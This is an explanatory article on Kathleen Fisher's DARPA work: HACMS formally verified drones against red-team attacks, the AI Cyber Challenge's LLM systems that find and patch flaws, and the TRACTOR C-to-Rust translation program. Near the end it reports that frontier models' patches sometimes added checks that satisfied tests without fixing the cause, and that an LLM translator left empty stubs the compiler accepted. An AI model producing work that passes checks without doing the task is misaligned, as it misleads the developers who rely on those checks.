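# Kathleen Fisher's Second Term at DARPA: AI, Formal Methods and Secure Software

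## Fisher's return to DARPA and what HACMS had left unsolved

Kathleen Fisher is a computer scientist who has worked twice at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US Department of Defense agency that funds high-risk research. In her first term, she created High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a program whose researchers used mathematical proof to protect a small drone and a full-sized helicopter from hackers. In her second term, she ran the agency's Information Innovation Office (I2O), which funds research on computing, AI and cybersecurity. Under her, the office backed several attempts to bring comparable protection to far more software, partly using AI. Most of that work uses AI to secure ordinary programs, which is a separate problem from verifying AI models themselves.

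According to DARPA, Fisher was a program manager in I2O from 2011 to 2014, returned as its deputy director in October 2021 and became director in May 2022. Between the two terms she was a professor at Tufts University and chaired its computer science department. After about three years as director she went to the research organisation RAND to head its cybersecurity initiative, as Lewin reported in *Ex-DARPA director to lead UK moonshot factory ARIA* (2025). Since February 2026 she has been chief executive of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder inspired by DARPA.

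### Who decides what at DARPA

DARPA has no laboratories. Its program managers, about 100 people on short fixed terms, pay companies and universities to do the research. Fisher (2021), in *Serving as a DARPA PM*, described the job from her own experience. A program manager thinks up a program, presents it to a council of the agency's leaders for thirty minutes, answers their questions for another thirty, picks the research teams and manages them. Fisher did all of this for HACMS, which cost $80 million over four and a half years, and she managed it for the first half of that time. John Launchbury and Raymond Richards also managed it.

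An office director is less directly involved in individual programs than a program manager is. According to DARPA (2016), in *Innovation at DARPA*, office directors and their deputies hire the program managers and shape the office's portfolio, while the subjects of individual programs come mainly from the program managers. An office may want a line of work but not get it because it has no one able and eager to run it. "Nothing happens unless a program manager is passionate about it," said Launchbury, who by then was director of I2O. The agency's director and deputy director make the final decision on each program. The office director must also agree, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), which adds that some ideas come from the leadership.

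When ARIA announced Fisher's appointment, it put her I2O portfolio at $500 million, with more than 50 programs and more than 20 program managers. It also loosely called the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest in automatic bug-fixing, "her" challenge. A director can fairly claim credit for hiring, setting the general direction and helping to approve programs, but the design of a program normally belongs to its program manager. Fisher can claim that fuller credit for HACMS because she was its program manager, but she oversaw the later programs as director.

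### Formal methods and memory safety

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for specifying what a program must do and proving that it does it. An engineer writes the specification in a logical language. A proof then shows that every possible run of the program meets the specification, whereas testing covers only the runs that somebody tried. A computer checks each step of the proof.

The techniques vary widely in how much effort they take and what they can guarantee. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, place type systems at the low-effort end. These are checks built into a programming language, and they work on any amount of code but exclude only simple errors. Interactive proof assistants are at the high-effort end. A specialist can use them to prove that a program does exactly what its specification demands, but in 2017 this took PhD-level skill and was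 limited to around 100,000 lines of code.

Much of HACMS depended on memory safety, the guarantee that a program cannot read or write memory it should not. The C language, still used for much low-level software, gives no such guarantee. If a C program copies a long message into a short slot without checking the length, the excess overwrites whatever is next to the slot, and an attacker who controls the message may be able to take over the machine. Fisher and colleagues recall a 2011 case in which researchers made a digital song that played normally on a PC but triggered this flaw in one car's CD player, letting them run their own code in the car. A missing check also caused Heartbleed, a bug found in 2014 in the widely used OpenSSL cryptographic library, which let attackers read secret keys from a computer's memory.

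### The vehicles and the attacks on them

The HACMS threat model (the description of the attackers a defence must withstand) covered attackers who had no physical access to the vehicle but knew everything about it, including its source code. Fisher and colleagues chose remote attackers because one person can remotely attack many vehicles at once over a wide area. They also assumed that the hardware was correct.

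The program's air team worked on an open-source quadcopter, which every researcher could take apart, and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter with room for two pilots. Only people with ties to Boeing could work on the helicopter. DARPA hired a red team, a group of security experts who try to break into systems, and gave it six weeks with the original vehicles and their documentation. The red team connected to the quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator's commands, crashed the operator's computer and took over the flying. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018) report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the red team broke into the helicopter's software in less than an hour.

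Three 18-month phases followed, each ending with another assessment. In the first, the researchers rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in Ivory, a restricted language whose compiler produces memory-safe C. They proved that the new system was memory safe, that it discarded any message that was malformed or not properly authenticated, and that it would eventually act on every valid message it received. The red team again had six weeks and all the source code, but failed to get in.

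The second phase dealt with the more realistic case in which replacing all of a vehicle's software is impractical. The team relied on seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that must run with full privileges. Researchers in Australia had already proved that seL4's code meets its specification. A program running on seL4 can reach memory or another program only through a "capability", a reference that carries a fixed set of rights. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes two theorems that follow from this design. The first is that no component can gain more authority than the system's access policy allows, and the second is that no component can change data unless the policy allows it.

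The engineers used this to split the mission computer into two partitions. One held the security-critical code, including all communication with the ground. The other held an ordinary copy of Linux and the camera software, neither of them verified. Then they gave the red team root access (full administrator control) to the Linux partition, as if an earlier attack had succeeded. After six weeks, the red team had found no way to break out of the partition or disturb the flight of either aircraft. In one test, they attacked from inside the quadcopter during flight and destroyed the camera application, but the quadcopter kept flying.

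The program ended in February 2017 with two attacks on the helicopter while it was flying with people on board. (ARIA's announcement puts the flight in 2014, but both Fisher and seL4's developers give 2017.) One attack came from a virus on a maintenance USB device and the other from malicious camera software, so the last phase went somewhat beyond the original threat model, which assumed a purely remote attacker. Neither attack affected safe flight. In 2021 DARPA invited anyone at the DEF CON hacker convention to break into the quadcopter by radio, and nobody succeeded.

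The red team's failure is not proof of security, but it is much better evidence than a public contest provides. The same attackers had easily beaten the original vehicles, they could read every line of the new code, and in the later rounds they started from the inside. The result applies to a particular mixture of parts, including an unverified commercial operating system on the helicopter's flight computer and a networking component written in standard C. According to seL4's developers, the argument linking the kernel's theorems to the security of the whole aircraft remained informal.

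Some attacks lay outside the guarantees by design. Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised user may order anything, including a crash, so a thief with valid credentials could do the same. Nor can a proof stop an enemy from jamming the radio. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) adds that where the communication protocol permits a harmful command, a correctly formed message can do damage that the quadcopter's software would not catch. The same paper notes that the autopilot never came into wide use, despite its guarantees.

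### What stood in the way

Fisher and her co-authors named five obstacles in their 2017 paper, of which slow performance looks the least serious. On the standard test of passing a message between programs, seL4 took 227 processor cycles, about 10 percent more than the 206 an unverified rival took.

People were scarcer than processor cycles. The paper cites an estimate from 2006 of fewer than 5,000 formal-methods experts in the whole world. And each of them gets through little code in a year, as the figures for seL4 show:

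| seL4, as of the 2017 paper | Amount | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| C code | about 10,000 lines | |
| Proof | about 480,000 lines | 48 lines of proof per line of C |
| Design and coding | 2 person-years | |
| Proving | 11 person-years | 5.5 years of proving per year of building |
| Research on proof tools | 9 person-years | 10 to 1, if added to the proving |

Published counts of the proof's size differ because it kept growing. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the seL4 kernel, gives 200,000 lines of proof for an early version and about 25 person-years for the entire effort. The seL4 project's *Fact Sheet* now gives 1.3 million lines. The proof grew partly because engineers have to update it when they change the kernel, a requirement Andronick (2022) stresses in *The seL4 Verification Journey*. The project reports no violation of a verified property since it completed the first proof in 2009.

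seL4 may be an unusually hard case. Fisher and colleagues point out that it is difficult even to write down what a correct microkernel is, and that its parts are too entangled to prove one at a time. CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy proved correct at the French institute INRIA, took three person-years for 42,000 lines of code and proof together. But even a generous reading of these numbers rules out proving everything. The original software on the helicopter's mission computer ran to 87,000 lines of C++. At seL4's rate, proving that much would take some 96 person-years if effort rose in step with the amount of code. Heiser (2026) writes that effort in fact grows with the square of the specification's size. If the specification grew as fast as the code, the figure would pass 800 person-years, though dividing the software into independent modules could bring it down. These are rough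 sums, but nobody plans a helicopter's software on either of them.

Proof also delays a product's release, and several of the verified systems in the 2017 paper lacked features users would expect. Fisher and colleagues thought full proof would probably always be too expensive for some businesses, such as web entertainment, unless regulators, courts or insurers compelled them to use it. They thought lighter tools were more promising for those businesses. Facebook's INFER checked each change to the company's code in under ten minutes, and developers had to fix any errors it found before they could submit the change. To run that fast, it ruled out only a couple of kinds of error.

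Then there are the assumptions. A proof holds only while its assumptions hold, and CompCert is the standard example. A compiler translates source code into instructions for the processor, and Leroy had proved that CompCert's translation preserves the meaning of the program. In 2011 John Regehr, a programming-languages researcher, reported that a tool which bombards compilers with random programs had turned up 325 bugs in various C compilers, CompCert among them. The CompCert bugs sat in a front end that the proof did not cover and in the model of the hardware that it took for granted. Neither contradicted the theorem. Yet a user with a wrongly compiled program would hardly have cared about the distinction. (The same experiment is also the best advertisement for the method. In the part of CompCert that the proof did cover, six years of processor time turned up none of the bugs that the tool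 had found in every other compiler.)

### The code that already exists

Fisher and colleagues drew some working rules from these projects, the first of which was not to verify existing code. Anyone who tries must work out from the program and its documentation what it was supposed to do, because nobody wrote a specification. The programmers also made many small choices without considering a later proof. Teams that write the code and the proof together know the intended properties from the start and can choose the version that is easier to prove.

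The advice is sound for a new kernel or compiler, but it offers little to anyone whose software is already running, which is nearly everyone. A partial answer was what Launchbury called a "seismic" retrofit, after the way builders strengthen old houses against earthquakes. Engineers put a verified kernel under the existing software, rebuild the few critical parts, and isolate the rest in a partition where it can do no harm. Boeing's own engineers did most of this work on the helicopter, which counts in the approach's favour.

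But the partition protects everything except the old code inside it. The camera software was as vulnerable at the end of HACMS as at the start, though the aircraft could fly without it. In a bank's payment system or a cryptographic library like OpenSSL, the old code is the critical part, so walling it off achieves nothing. seL4's developers acknowledge that the approach helps less as security comes to depend on many trusted components, or on large ones. For such code, the remaining choices are to find and fix its flaws, to rewrite it in a safer language, or to make proof so much less work that the old rule no longer applies.

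Six months after taking over the office, Fisher addressed the question of scale in her slides *Resilient, adaptable, and secure systems* (November 2022). They open with the Little Bird under the heading "Formal methods can work". Three slides later, she presents a plan to build systems "with proofs of correctness". One of the means she lists is "Leverage AI/ML [machine learning] to scale faster", but she doesn't explain how. Beside the plan, she lists 17 I2O programs, a few of them already aimed at old software, such as one on patching programs with assurance and another on improving large legacy systems. The list does not yet include the AI Cyber Challenge, TRACTOR or PROVERS.

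## The AI Cyber Challenge: finding and patching flaws automatically

In August 2023, nine months after Fisher's slides, DARPA announced a contest to secure existing code. The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) asked teams to build cyber reasoning systems, which find and patch vulnerabilities in other software without human help. The targets were open-source projects that hospitals, utilities and other critical services depend on. Andrew Carney oversaw the contest as program manager under Fisher, the office director. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US government funder of health research, joined in March 2024 and added to the prize money.

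All seven finalists used large language models (LLMs), which are AI models that are trained on text and code and can write and explain programs. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits for their models, or $50,000 per finalist. Microsoft gave cloud-computing credits for the semifinal.

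Forty-two teams entered that semifinal, which ended at the DEF CON convention in August 2024. Their systems found 37 percent of the flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 25 percent. DARPA (2024) announced awards of $2 million for each of the top seven teams, which went on to the final. The final's scored round ran for about 143 hours in the summer of 2025, and the rules forbade human intervention. At DEF CON that August, Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won the first prize of $4 million. Trail of Bits, a New York security company, won $3 million, and Theori, a US and South Korean security company, won $1.5 million.

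### One flaw, from search to score

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the final in *SoK*. They studied the finalists' code and the organisers' database, and questioned all seven teams. Many of these researchers competed in the contest or helped to run it, and the lead author works at Georgia Tech, so their account is well informed but not independent.

One of the smaller targets was shadowsocks-libev, a networking tool of about 19,000 lines of C. The organisers planted five flaws in one large function that reads JSON, a common text format for data. All five were buffer overflows, the kind of memory error used in the attack on the car's CD player.

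Each task began with a message simulating either a new release, for which the system had to search the whole project, or a proposed change, which it had to check. The Shadowsocks task was a whole-project search. Wireshark, the largest target, has 4.9 million lines of code, so a system needs a way to choose where to look. Five of the seven teams combined LLMs with static analysers (tools that examine code without running it) to list suspicious places and discard the weakest candidates.

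Meanwhile, every system ran fuzzers, which feed a program partly random inputs and detect crashes. A typical fuzzer keeps any input that reaches new code and varies it further. It needs a harness, a small program that passes each input to one part of the project. It also needs a sanitizer, which adds checks that stop the run when the program misuses memory. The organisers had meant the shadowsocks flaws to be easy to find by fuzzing, so that the flaws would test the systems' ability to patch rather than to find them.

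Random input is much less effective when the code first checks for a specific format, such as a well-formed PDF. Six teams therefore used LLMs to write starting inputs for the fuzzers, or short scripts to generate them. Five also built LLM agents that read the code, worked out how to reach the suspect line, and directly constructed inputs that would trigger the flaw.

A proof of vulnerability is an input that reliably triggers the flaw. Unlike a static analyser's warning, it shows that the flaw is real, though it is not a mathematical proof. The system then has to check whether the flaw duplicates one it has already found. This was difficult in shadowsocks because the five overflows differed only by line number, and systems that grouped crashes by function counted them as one flaw.

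Next, an LLM received the crash report, searched the project for the cause and wrote a candidate patch. The usual fix for an overflow is a length check. The system then rebuilt the project with the patch and replayed the proof of vulnerability. All but one team's system also ran the project's own tests. If a step failed, the system sent the error back to the LLM for another attempt. Three systems patched shadowsocks flaws without having a proof of vulnerability for them, in some cases because the LLM recognised the repeated mistake and corrected every instance.

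The organisers tested each patch against the proofs of vulnerability from all the teams. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), they also checked the patches by hand after the contest. A good patch earned 3 to 6 points, a proof of vulnerability 1 or 2, and a correct verdict on a static analyser's warning at most 1. Earlier submissions earned more. Teams could also bundle the findings that belonged to one flaw, which added up to 7 points to their score, or subtracted up to 7 if the bundle was wrong. The weights reflected how much of a developer's time each item would save or waste. A multiplier slightly reduced the scores of inaccurate teams, so a team that was right half the time on a challenge lost 6 percent of its points there.

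### How the top two teams used LLMs

According to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), the finalists disagreed about whether AI should replace or supplement the older tools. The top two teams both kept them but divided the work differently.

Team Atlanta built its system, Atlantis, as an ensemble, adding any technique that found something the others missed. Atlantis ran several kinds of fuzzer together with concolic execution, which calculates what input would send a program down an untried branch. LLMs wrote starting inputs and descriptions of complicated file formats for the fuzzers, and other LLM agents searched for flaws directly. Atlantis had eight patching agents of varied design, two of them off-the-shelf coding tools, and stopped as soon as one produced a patch that passed the checks.

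Trail of Bits' system, Buttercup, had fewer parts. Its engineers broke the job into fixed steps and used an LLM only where older tools did badly. To find flaws, Buttercup used standard fuzzing, while LLMs supplied extra inputs and made some direct attempts at a proof of vulnerability. Four LLM agents handled patching in sequence. The first diagnosed the cause, the second chose a strategy, the third wrote the patch and the fourth studied any failure. The team avoided the most expensive reasoning models because it thought a mid-priced one could handle a problem that was small enough.

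Atlantis used $73,900 of cloud computing and $29,400 of LLM credits, while Buttercup used $18,500 and $21,100. LLM credits made up more than half of Buttercup's spending, although it was designed to use LLMs sparingly, and under a third of the spending for Atlantis, which had LLM agents throughout. Atlantis ran many more fuzzers, which need a lot of processor time. Buttercup scored more points per dollar, even though it had almost stopped scoring by the middle of the round.

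### What the scoreboard hid

| Team | Final score | Correct proofs of vulnerability / submitted | Correct patches / submitted | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 / 43 | 31 / 37 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 / 31 | 19 / 24 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 34 / 55 | 20 / 63 | $31,800 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 / 35 | 14 / 60 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 / 31 | 11 / 11 | $57,800 |
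| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 / 45 | 3 / 4 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 3 | $7,800 |

*Calculated from the submission counts and accuracy rates that Zhang and colleagues report, leaving out duplicates.*

Atlanta's lead looks like a victory for its methods, but Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to stability. Atlantis kept scoring through all seven phases of the round. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on and then stalled, probably because a Wireshark challenge needed about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's central scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered. The team 42-b3yond-6ug found nearly as many flaws as Atlanta, but a bug in its submission code cost it most of its patch points. (Atlantis had a failure of its own, on every challenge from one Java project.)

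Theori was about 7 points ahead of Trail of Bits before penalties, but it lost 16 points for wrong submissions and so missed second place and the larger prize.

To see what the systems should have been able to do, Zhang and colleagues ran simpler tools on the same 63 planted flaws in the laboratory. Plain fuzzing found 34 of them: 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. A basic LLM patching agent, given the crashing inputs, correctly fixed 31. They estimate that a system that did only this, but reliably, would have finished in the top three.

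The LLMs still appear to have helped. The contest systems found 22 flaws that plain fuzzing had missed, and Zhang and colleagues credit the LLMs with most of them because few teams had improved their fuzzers in any other way. In 15 of the 22 cases, the system had a proposed code change to examine, which narrowed the search. But nobody has yet put all the teams' techniques on one platform and removed them one at a time, so the LLMs' contribution remains an inference. Low scores are even harder to interpret, because they could result from a weak method or from a technical fault such as a full disk.

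### The final's numbers

Of the 63 planted flaws, the systems together found 54 (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent). Patches took 45 minutes on average. CyberScoop and others reported 77 and 61 percent because DARPA announced 70 planted flaws at the prize-giving, a number the organisers corrected after a recount.

The most quoted cost, about $152, is the cost per successful task, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. A task could be a proof of vulnerability, a patch, a verdict on a warning or a bundle, so one flaw could yield several successes for each of several teams. The same slides give total spending as $359,000. At $152 each, that would pay for about 2,360 successes, but the teams made only 590 distinct submissions, including incorrect ones. To reach $152, DARPA may have counted duplicates, or only part of the spending. Dividing the full $359,000 by the 54 different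 flaws, planted and real, that DARPA counted as patched gives about $6,600 per flaw. That overstates what one system would cost, because seven teams were paying to look for the same flaws.

Because the organisers planted the flaws, they knew how many there were and could count the misses. No LLM could have seen these flaws in its training data. But the 86 percent doesn't carry over to real software. The organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on old ones, and deliberately made some easy to find. A few were backdoors marked with the word "flag", which a patch only had to delete. The changes with planted flaws were at most 1,407 lines long, while the proposed changes with nothing planted in them ranged from 3,200 lines to over a million. Five projects also dropped out of the scoring because they had no harness, which is common in real software.

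The flaws nobody had planted are better evidence than the planted ones, though nobody knows how many the systems missed. DARPA counted 18, six in C and twelve in Java. The systems patched eleven of the Java flaws and none of the C ones. Six is a small sample, but C is the language of most concern for memory safety. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws, 12 of them patched. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that an independent team trying to reproduce the findings confirmed 27 issues. Some of these did not matter, either because developers had already fixed them or because they fell outside what a project regards as a security problem. Apache POI, a Java library for office documents, for example, warns its users to expect errors of any type when it processes a file.

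### A patch that passes its tests

A single input can show that a flaw exists, but showing that a patch has removed it requires a claim about every possible input. Showing that the patch broke nothing else requires a specification. The critical components in HACMS had one, but these open-source projects did not, so they had to rely on replaying the crash and running a set of tests instead.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often patches that pass automatic checks are still wrong. They gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the crashing inputs for the 63 planted flaws. Two experts then reviewed the 53 patches that passed every automatic check and found that 20 were wrong. The basic agent did worse, with 26 wrong out of 57. Some patches stopped an endless loop after an arbitrary number of rounds without fixing its cause. One stopped an image library from crashing but made it produce the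 wrong colours along edges. A patch to shadowsocks added a stray instruction that made part of the encoding logic unreachable.

The best contest systems were more accurate. About 16 percent of the patches Team Atlanta submitted were wrong, as were 21 percent of Trail of Bits' patches. Shellphish submitted only 11 patches, but all were right, perhaps because its system fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting the patch.

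### Descent from HACMS

DARPA's web page on its formal-methods work does not list the AI Cyber Challenge. The challenge's closer predecessor is the Cyber Grand Challenge, a DARPA contest of 2014 to 2016 in which automatic systems found, exploited and patched flaws in compiled programs on a simplified operating system. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of a cyber reasoning system to that contest, and *ATLANTIS* (2025), Team Atlanta's technical report, describes the AI Cyber Challenge as building on it. Tyler Nighswander of Theori also links the two contests, having been on the team that won in 2016.

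Fisher discussed the contest at some length in a podcast, DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), but did not mention HACMS. She said the competitors had expected traditional program analysis to win and had discovered that AI had "a ton to add". She called the result a technical miracle and just the first step. She came closest to the language of formal methods when she said the contest points towards a future "where software does what it's supposed to do and nothing else".

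That describes the aim of a proof of correctness well, but the contest was not designed to produce one. Its systems removed particular flaws without proving anything about the surrounding code. The tools had a small connection to the older work, since Theori's system took some of its leads from Infer, the Facebook tool in Fisher's 2017 paper. Otherwise, the two programs used almost entirely different methods, though both involved Fisher and were concerned with insecure software.

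### The released systems in 2026

The teams had to publish their systems as open source to collect their prize money, and all seven did. More than six months later, Chin and colleagues found the systems largely unusable by anyone else. Each depended on the contest's cloud set-up, which the organisers had shut down, though some teams had since added versions that run locally. Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines. Chin and colleagues, who belong to Team Atlanta, built a common framework called OSS-CRS that runs such systems on one machine and caps their spending on LLMs. The Open Source Security Foundation adopted it in April 2026 (Georgia Tech, 2026). Team Atlanta has since used it to find 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, according to Woeste, and the Fuzzing Brain team has found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects. Developers have already patched 36 of those 62.

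DARPA and ARPA-H also offered the finalists $1.4 million for using their systems on important software. Cybersecurity Dive reported that by March 2026 the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and had earned $830,000 of the money. Companies that run critical infrastructure have been slower to take an interest. Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five of them, and Nighswander mainly blamed red tape.

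General-purpose AI agents have caught up on patching. In February 2026, Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* tested ten combinations of commercial coding agent and model on the contest's 63 planted flaws, without special instructions. The best combination fixed about 45 correctly, compared with 43 for all seven contest systems combined. The comparison favors the agents, which were given the crashing input and handled one flaw at a time, whereas the contest systems had to find the flaws first. Still, anyone can buy such an agent, while each finalist took up to two years to build its system.

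Finding flaws no longer requires a contest system. In November 2026 OpenAI described a pipeline that confirmed and drafted patches for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, each of which could let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. According to OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, the run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. The kernel is written mostly in C, and the contest systems had patched no real flaws in that language. Some of the former finalists told Cybersecurity Dive that their tools do similar work far more cheaply than the big AI companies' models. They may be right, but one finalist, Theori, sells its system, and nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of tools on the same code.

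Patch correctness is still the weak point. Even with the best agent in Team Atlanta's test, about 20 percent of the patches that passed every automatic check were wrong. Choosing among several agents' patches helped somewhat. Later in 2026, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested two newer models on six complicated real vulnerabilities for *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. The models seldom fixed one completely. They often closed only some of the routes to the flaw, or added a check that satisfied the tests without fixing the cause.

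## TRACTOR: translating C into Rust

In July 2024, shortly before the AI Cyber Challenge's semifinal, I2O announced Translating All C to Rust (TRACTOR), a program to replace flawed C code instead of patching it. TRACTOR aims to automatically convert old C programs into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects most code that could misuse memory. According to DARPA's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities Once and For All* (2024), software engineers had come to agree that bug-finding tools were not enough.

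The idea for TRACTOR came from its program manager, Dan Wallach. In *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, he dates his proposal to replace C to December 2022. By March 2023, DARPA was asking when he could start. The agency announced TRACTOR in July 2024, took proposals until November and began work with six teams in June 2025. Wallach therefore joined the office and developed the program while Fisher was director, but her roughly three-year term was ending as the research began.

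Programmers can already rewrite C in Rust by hand, as Google has for sensitive parts of Android. The obstacle is cost. Wallach cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion for a billion lines, or $1,000 a line.

### How Rust rules out memory errors

A C program can keep the address of a piece of memory after freeing that memory. If it later uses the address, it may read or overwrite whatever is now stored there. Rust prevents this with rules that the compiler checks before the program runs.

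Every value in Rust has exactly one owner, such as a variable, and the program frees the value's memory when the owner goes out of scope. If the program hands the value to a new owner, the compiler rejects any later use of the old name, so two parts of a program cannot both free the same memory. Code can also borrow a value through a reference, without owning it. The compiler allows either any number of references that only read the value or a single reference that can change it at a time, and no reference may outlast the value. For example, a program cannot add to a list while it still holds a reference to an item in it. In C, the addition might move the list and leave the old address pointing to freed memory.

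Buffer overflows need a different defence, because the compiler often cannot determine which array position a program will access. Rust arrays carry their length, and the running program stops if it tries to access a position beyond the end. The attack on the car's CD player would have crashed the software instead of giving the attacker control. A crash can still do harm. Wallach cites an outage at the internet company Cloudflare in November 2025, when a Rust program stopped because an expected value was missing.

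Some jobs, such as calling C code, need operations that the compiler cannot check. A programmer can permit them by marking the code `unsafe`, but must then make sure it is correct. A translator can use the same marking to avoid the harder work of producing Rust that the compiler can check. In *Automatically Translating C to Rust*, Hong and Ryu (2025) criticise existing tools for relying on features whose safety the compiler does not check.

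### One greeting in three versions

Wallach illustrates the problem with a C program that has one working line, `printf("Hello, %s\n", argv[1])`. It prints "Hello," and the first word the user typed after the program's name. If the user typed nothing after the name, `argv[1]` is a null pointer, which doesn't point to any data. Printing a null pointer as text is undefined behaviour, meaning that the C standard allows the compiled program to do anything. In practice, the program crashes on some systems and prints "(null)" in place of the word on others.

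The second version comes from c2rust, a tool that converts C into Rust by fixed rules, without an LLM. It turns the three-line program into about 35 lines of Rust, which Wallach calls "bug-for-bug compatible". The new code still calls C's `printf` and finds the user's word using an offset from a raw memory address. Both operations are in unsafe code, so the compiler accepts them and the original problem remains.

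Wallach's third version is safe Rust, written by hand, though his slide has a stray ampersand that the compiler would reject. It calls Rust's standard library to get the user's word, and the library returns either text or an explicit "nothing". The compiler does not let a programmer treat "nothing" as text, so the programmer has to decide what the program should do in that case. Wallach chose to print the greeting with no name. An error message would have been just as reasonable, and the C code doesn't show which its author would have wanted.

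Copying the old behaviour can be wrong. Another of Wallach's examples checks a password by copying the user's guess into an eight-byte buffer next to a flag that records success. A long guess overwrites the flag, and the program lets the attacker in. Google's Gemini translated this into safe Rust that keeps the attacker out. Even the correct password overruns the buffer by one byte, because C adds an end marker to its eight characters, so the C program has undefined behaviour on the input it was written to accept.

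MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which tests the teams' tools for DARPA, judges such cases against the compiled C program. If that program reliably produces some output on the test machine, the Rust should produce the same output, even where the C standard does not guarantee it. Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues (2026) set out this rule in *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators*. For now, though, they leave tests with known undefined behaviour out of the automatic scoring and assess them informally. They are unsure whether a translator should preserve such behaviour or stop with an error, but they consider changing it without the developer's involvement the most dangerous choice.

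### How two of the teams translate

Galois, a formal methods company, works with the software company Immunant and two universities. Its translator, CRISP, rewrites the code in many small steps, using LLMs and symbolic tools, which reason about code by fixed rules. The symbolic analysis guides the LLM's rewrites and discards bad ones. According to Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR*, this limits how much the LLM makes up and avoids giving it more code than it can take in.

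A second tool, CLEAR, compares the Rust translation with the original C. Compilers can translate both languages into a common intermediate form called LLVM, and CLEAR uses a mathematical definition of what LLVM code means. It cross-checks traces, which are records of what each program does as it runs. It is also meant to handle concurrent programs, whose parts run at the same time. Galois describes CLEAR both as a testing tool and as a way to formally verify that the two programs are equivalent. Comparing traces covers only the runs compared, so formal verification would also need an argument that extends the result to all other runs.

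Intel's IDEAS tool uses an LLM for all the translation but gives it little freedom. As Arvinte and Cornelius (2026) explain in *IDEAS for TRACTOR*, ordinary software first works out which parts of the C program depend on which. It then takes the functions, data structures and global variables one at a time, starting with those that depend on nothing else. For each item, it gives the LLM the C code, the relevant Rust code translated so far and examples of how the rest of the C program uses the item. The examples matter because C code often does not state what kind of data a pointer leads to, and only the code using the pointer shows this.

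The LLM writes a Rust version under a setting that forbids unsafe code. If the compiler rejects it, IDEAS prompts the LLM again. The LLM then writes a thin wrapper that lets the remaining C code call the Rust function. The wrapper may contain unsafe code, but its inputs and outputs must match those of the C function exactly. IDEAS replaces the C function with the wrapper, builds the mixed C and Rust program and runs any existing tests. If a test fails, the LLM redoes that item. At the end, IDEAS can discard the wrappers and leave only safe Rust.

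Intel tried this on about 112,000 lines of C from libgit2, a library version of the Git system for tracking changes to code, without running any tests along the way. Translating some 4,600 items cost roughly $2,500, or two cents a line. The Rust compiled with no unsafe code, but commands such as `git blame`, which shows who last changed each line of a file, crashed immediately. One cause was a comparison of two memory addresses where the program should have compared what was stored there, a mistake that doesn't violate memory safety. The LLM had also left some functions as empty stubs, which the compiler accepted.

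After eight hours of human work with an AI agent and $6.50 in fees, the library's benchmark script ran without crashing. The output of `git blame` then matched the original's exactly on one large repository. Even with the repairs, the translation cost a tiny fraction of $1,000 a line, but matching one command's output does not show that the whole library works.

### What the laboratory measures

The laboratory tests whether a translation behaves correctly by running it and the C program on the same inputs and comparing their printed output, exit codes and, for libraries, the data they return. Okhravi and colleagues say explicitly that they claim only this test-based equivalence. The teams see some of the C programs six months ahead, and the laboratory keeps others hidden.

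To measure safety, a modified Rust compiler counts the operations that actually require unsafe code, such as following a raw pointer. The count does not show whether a better translator could have avoided them. A Rust library that replaces a C library has to accept C pointers, so it needs some unsafe code. One team wrote a safe function and an unsafe wrapper for it, as intended, but the wrapper did all the work and never called the safe function.

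DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust* sets the goal of matching the quality and style of a skilled Rust developer. Reviewers therefore score each translation from 1 to 5 on six dimensions: project structure; ownership and data flow; error handling and unsafe code; types and abstractions; control flow; and interface and documentation. A score of 1 means a reviewer would reject the code, and a 5 means it could serve as a teaching example. The laboratory also measures how many lines a tool translates per hour and how the Rust program's running time and memory use compare with the original's.

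The tests released for TRACTOR by September 2026 consist of two batteries of mostly small programs and three larger projects. The first battery leaves out heap memory, which a program requests and gives back as it runs, so it hardly tests the errors that Rust's ownership rules are best at preventing. The second battery adds heap memory, data that several parts of a program can change, and a few programs from a contest for deliberately misleading C. The three projects are a 380-line library for generating textures, the 6,611-line cryptographic library SPHINCS+ and a modified libgit2 of around 100,000 lines.

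### Pass rates and the causes of failure

The six teams' tools passed an average of 82.2 percent of the programs in the first battery. *ORBIT* (Farrukh, Palit and colleagues, 2026) takes this figure from the laboratory's first evaluation report. The best tool failed on 1.3 percent of the programs and the worst on 52 percent. Only two of the six handled a program built around integer underflow, in which a number falls below the smallest value its type can hold.

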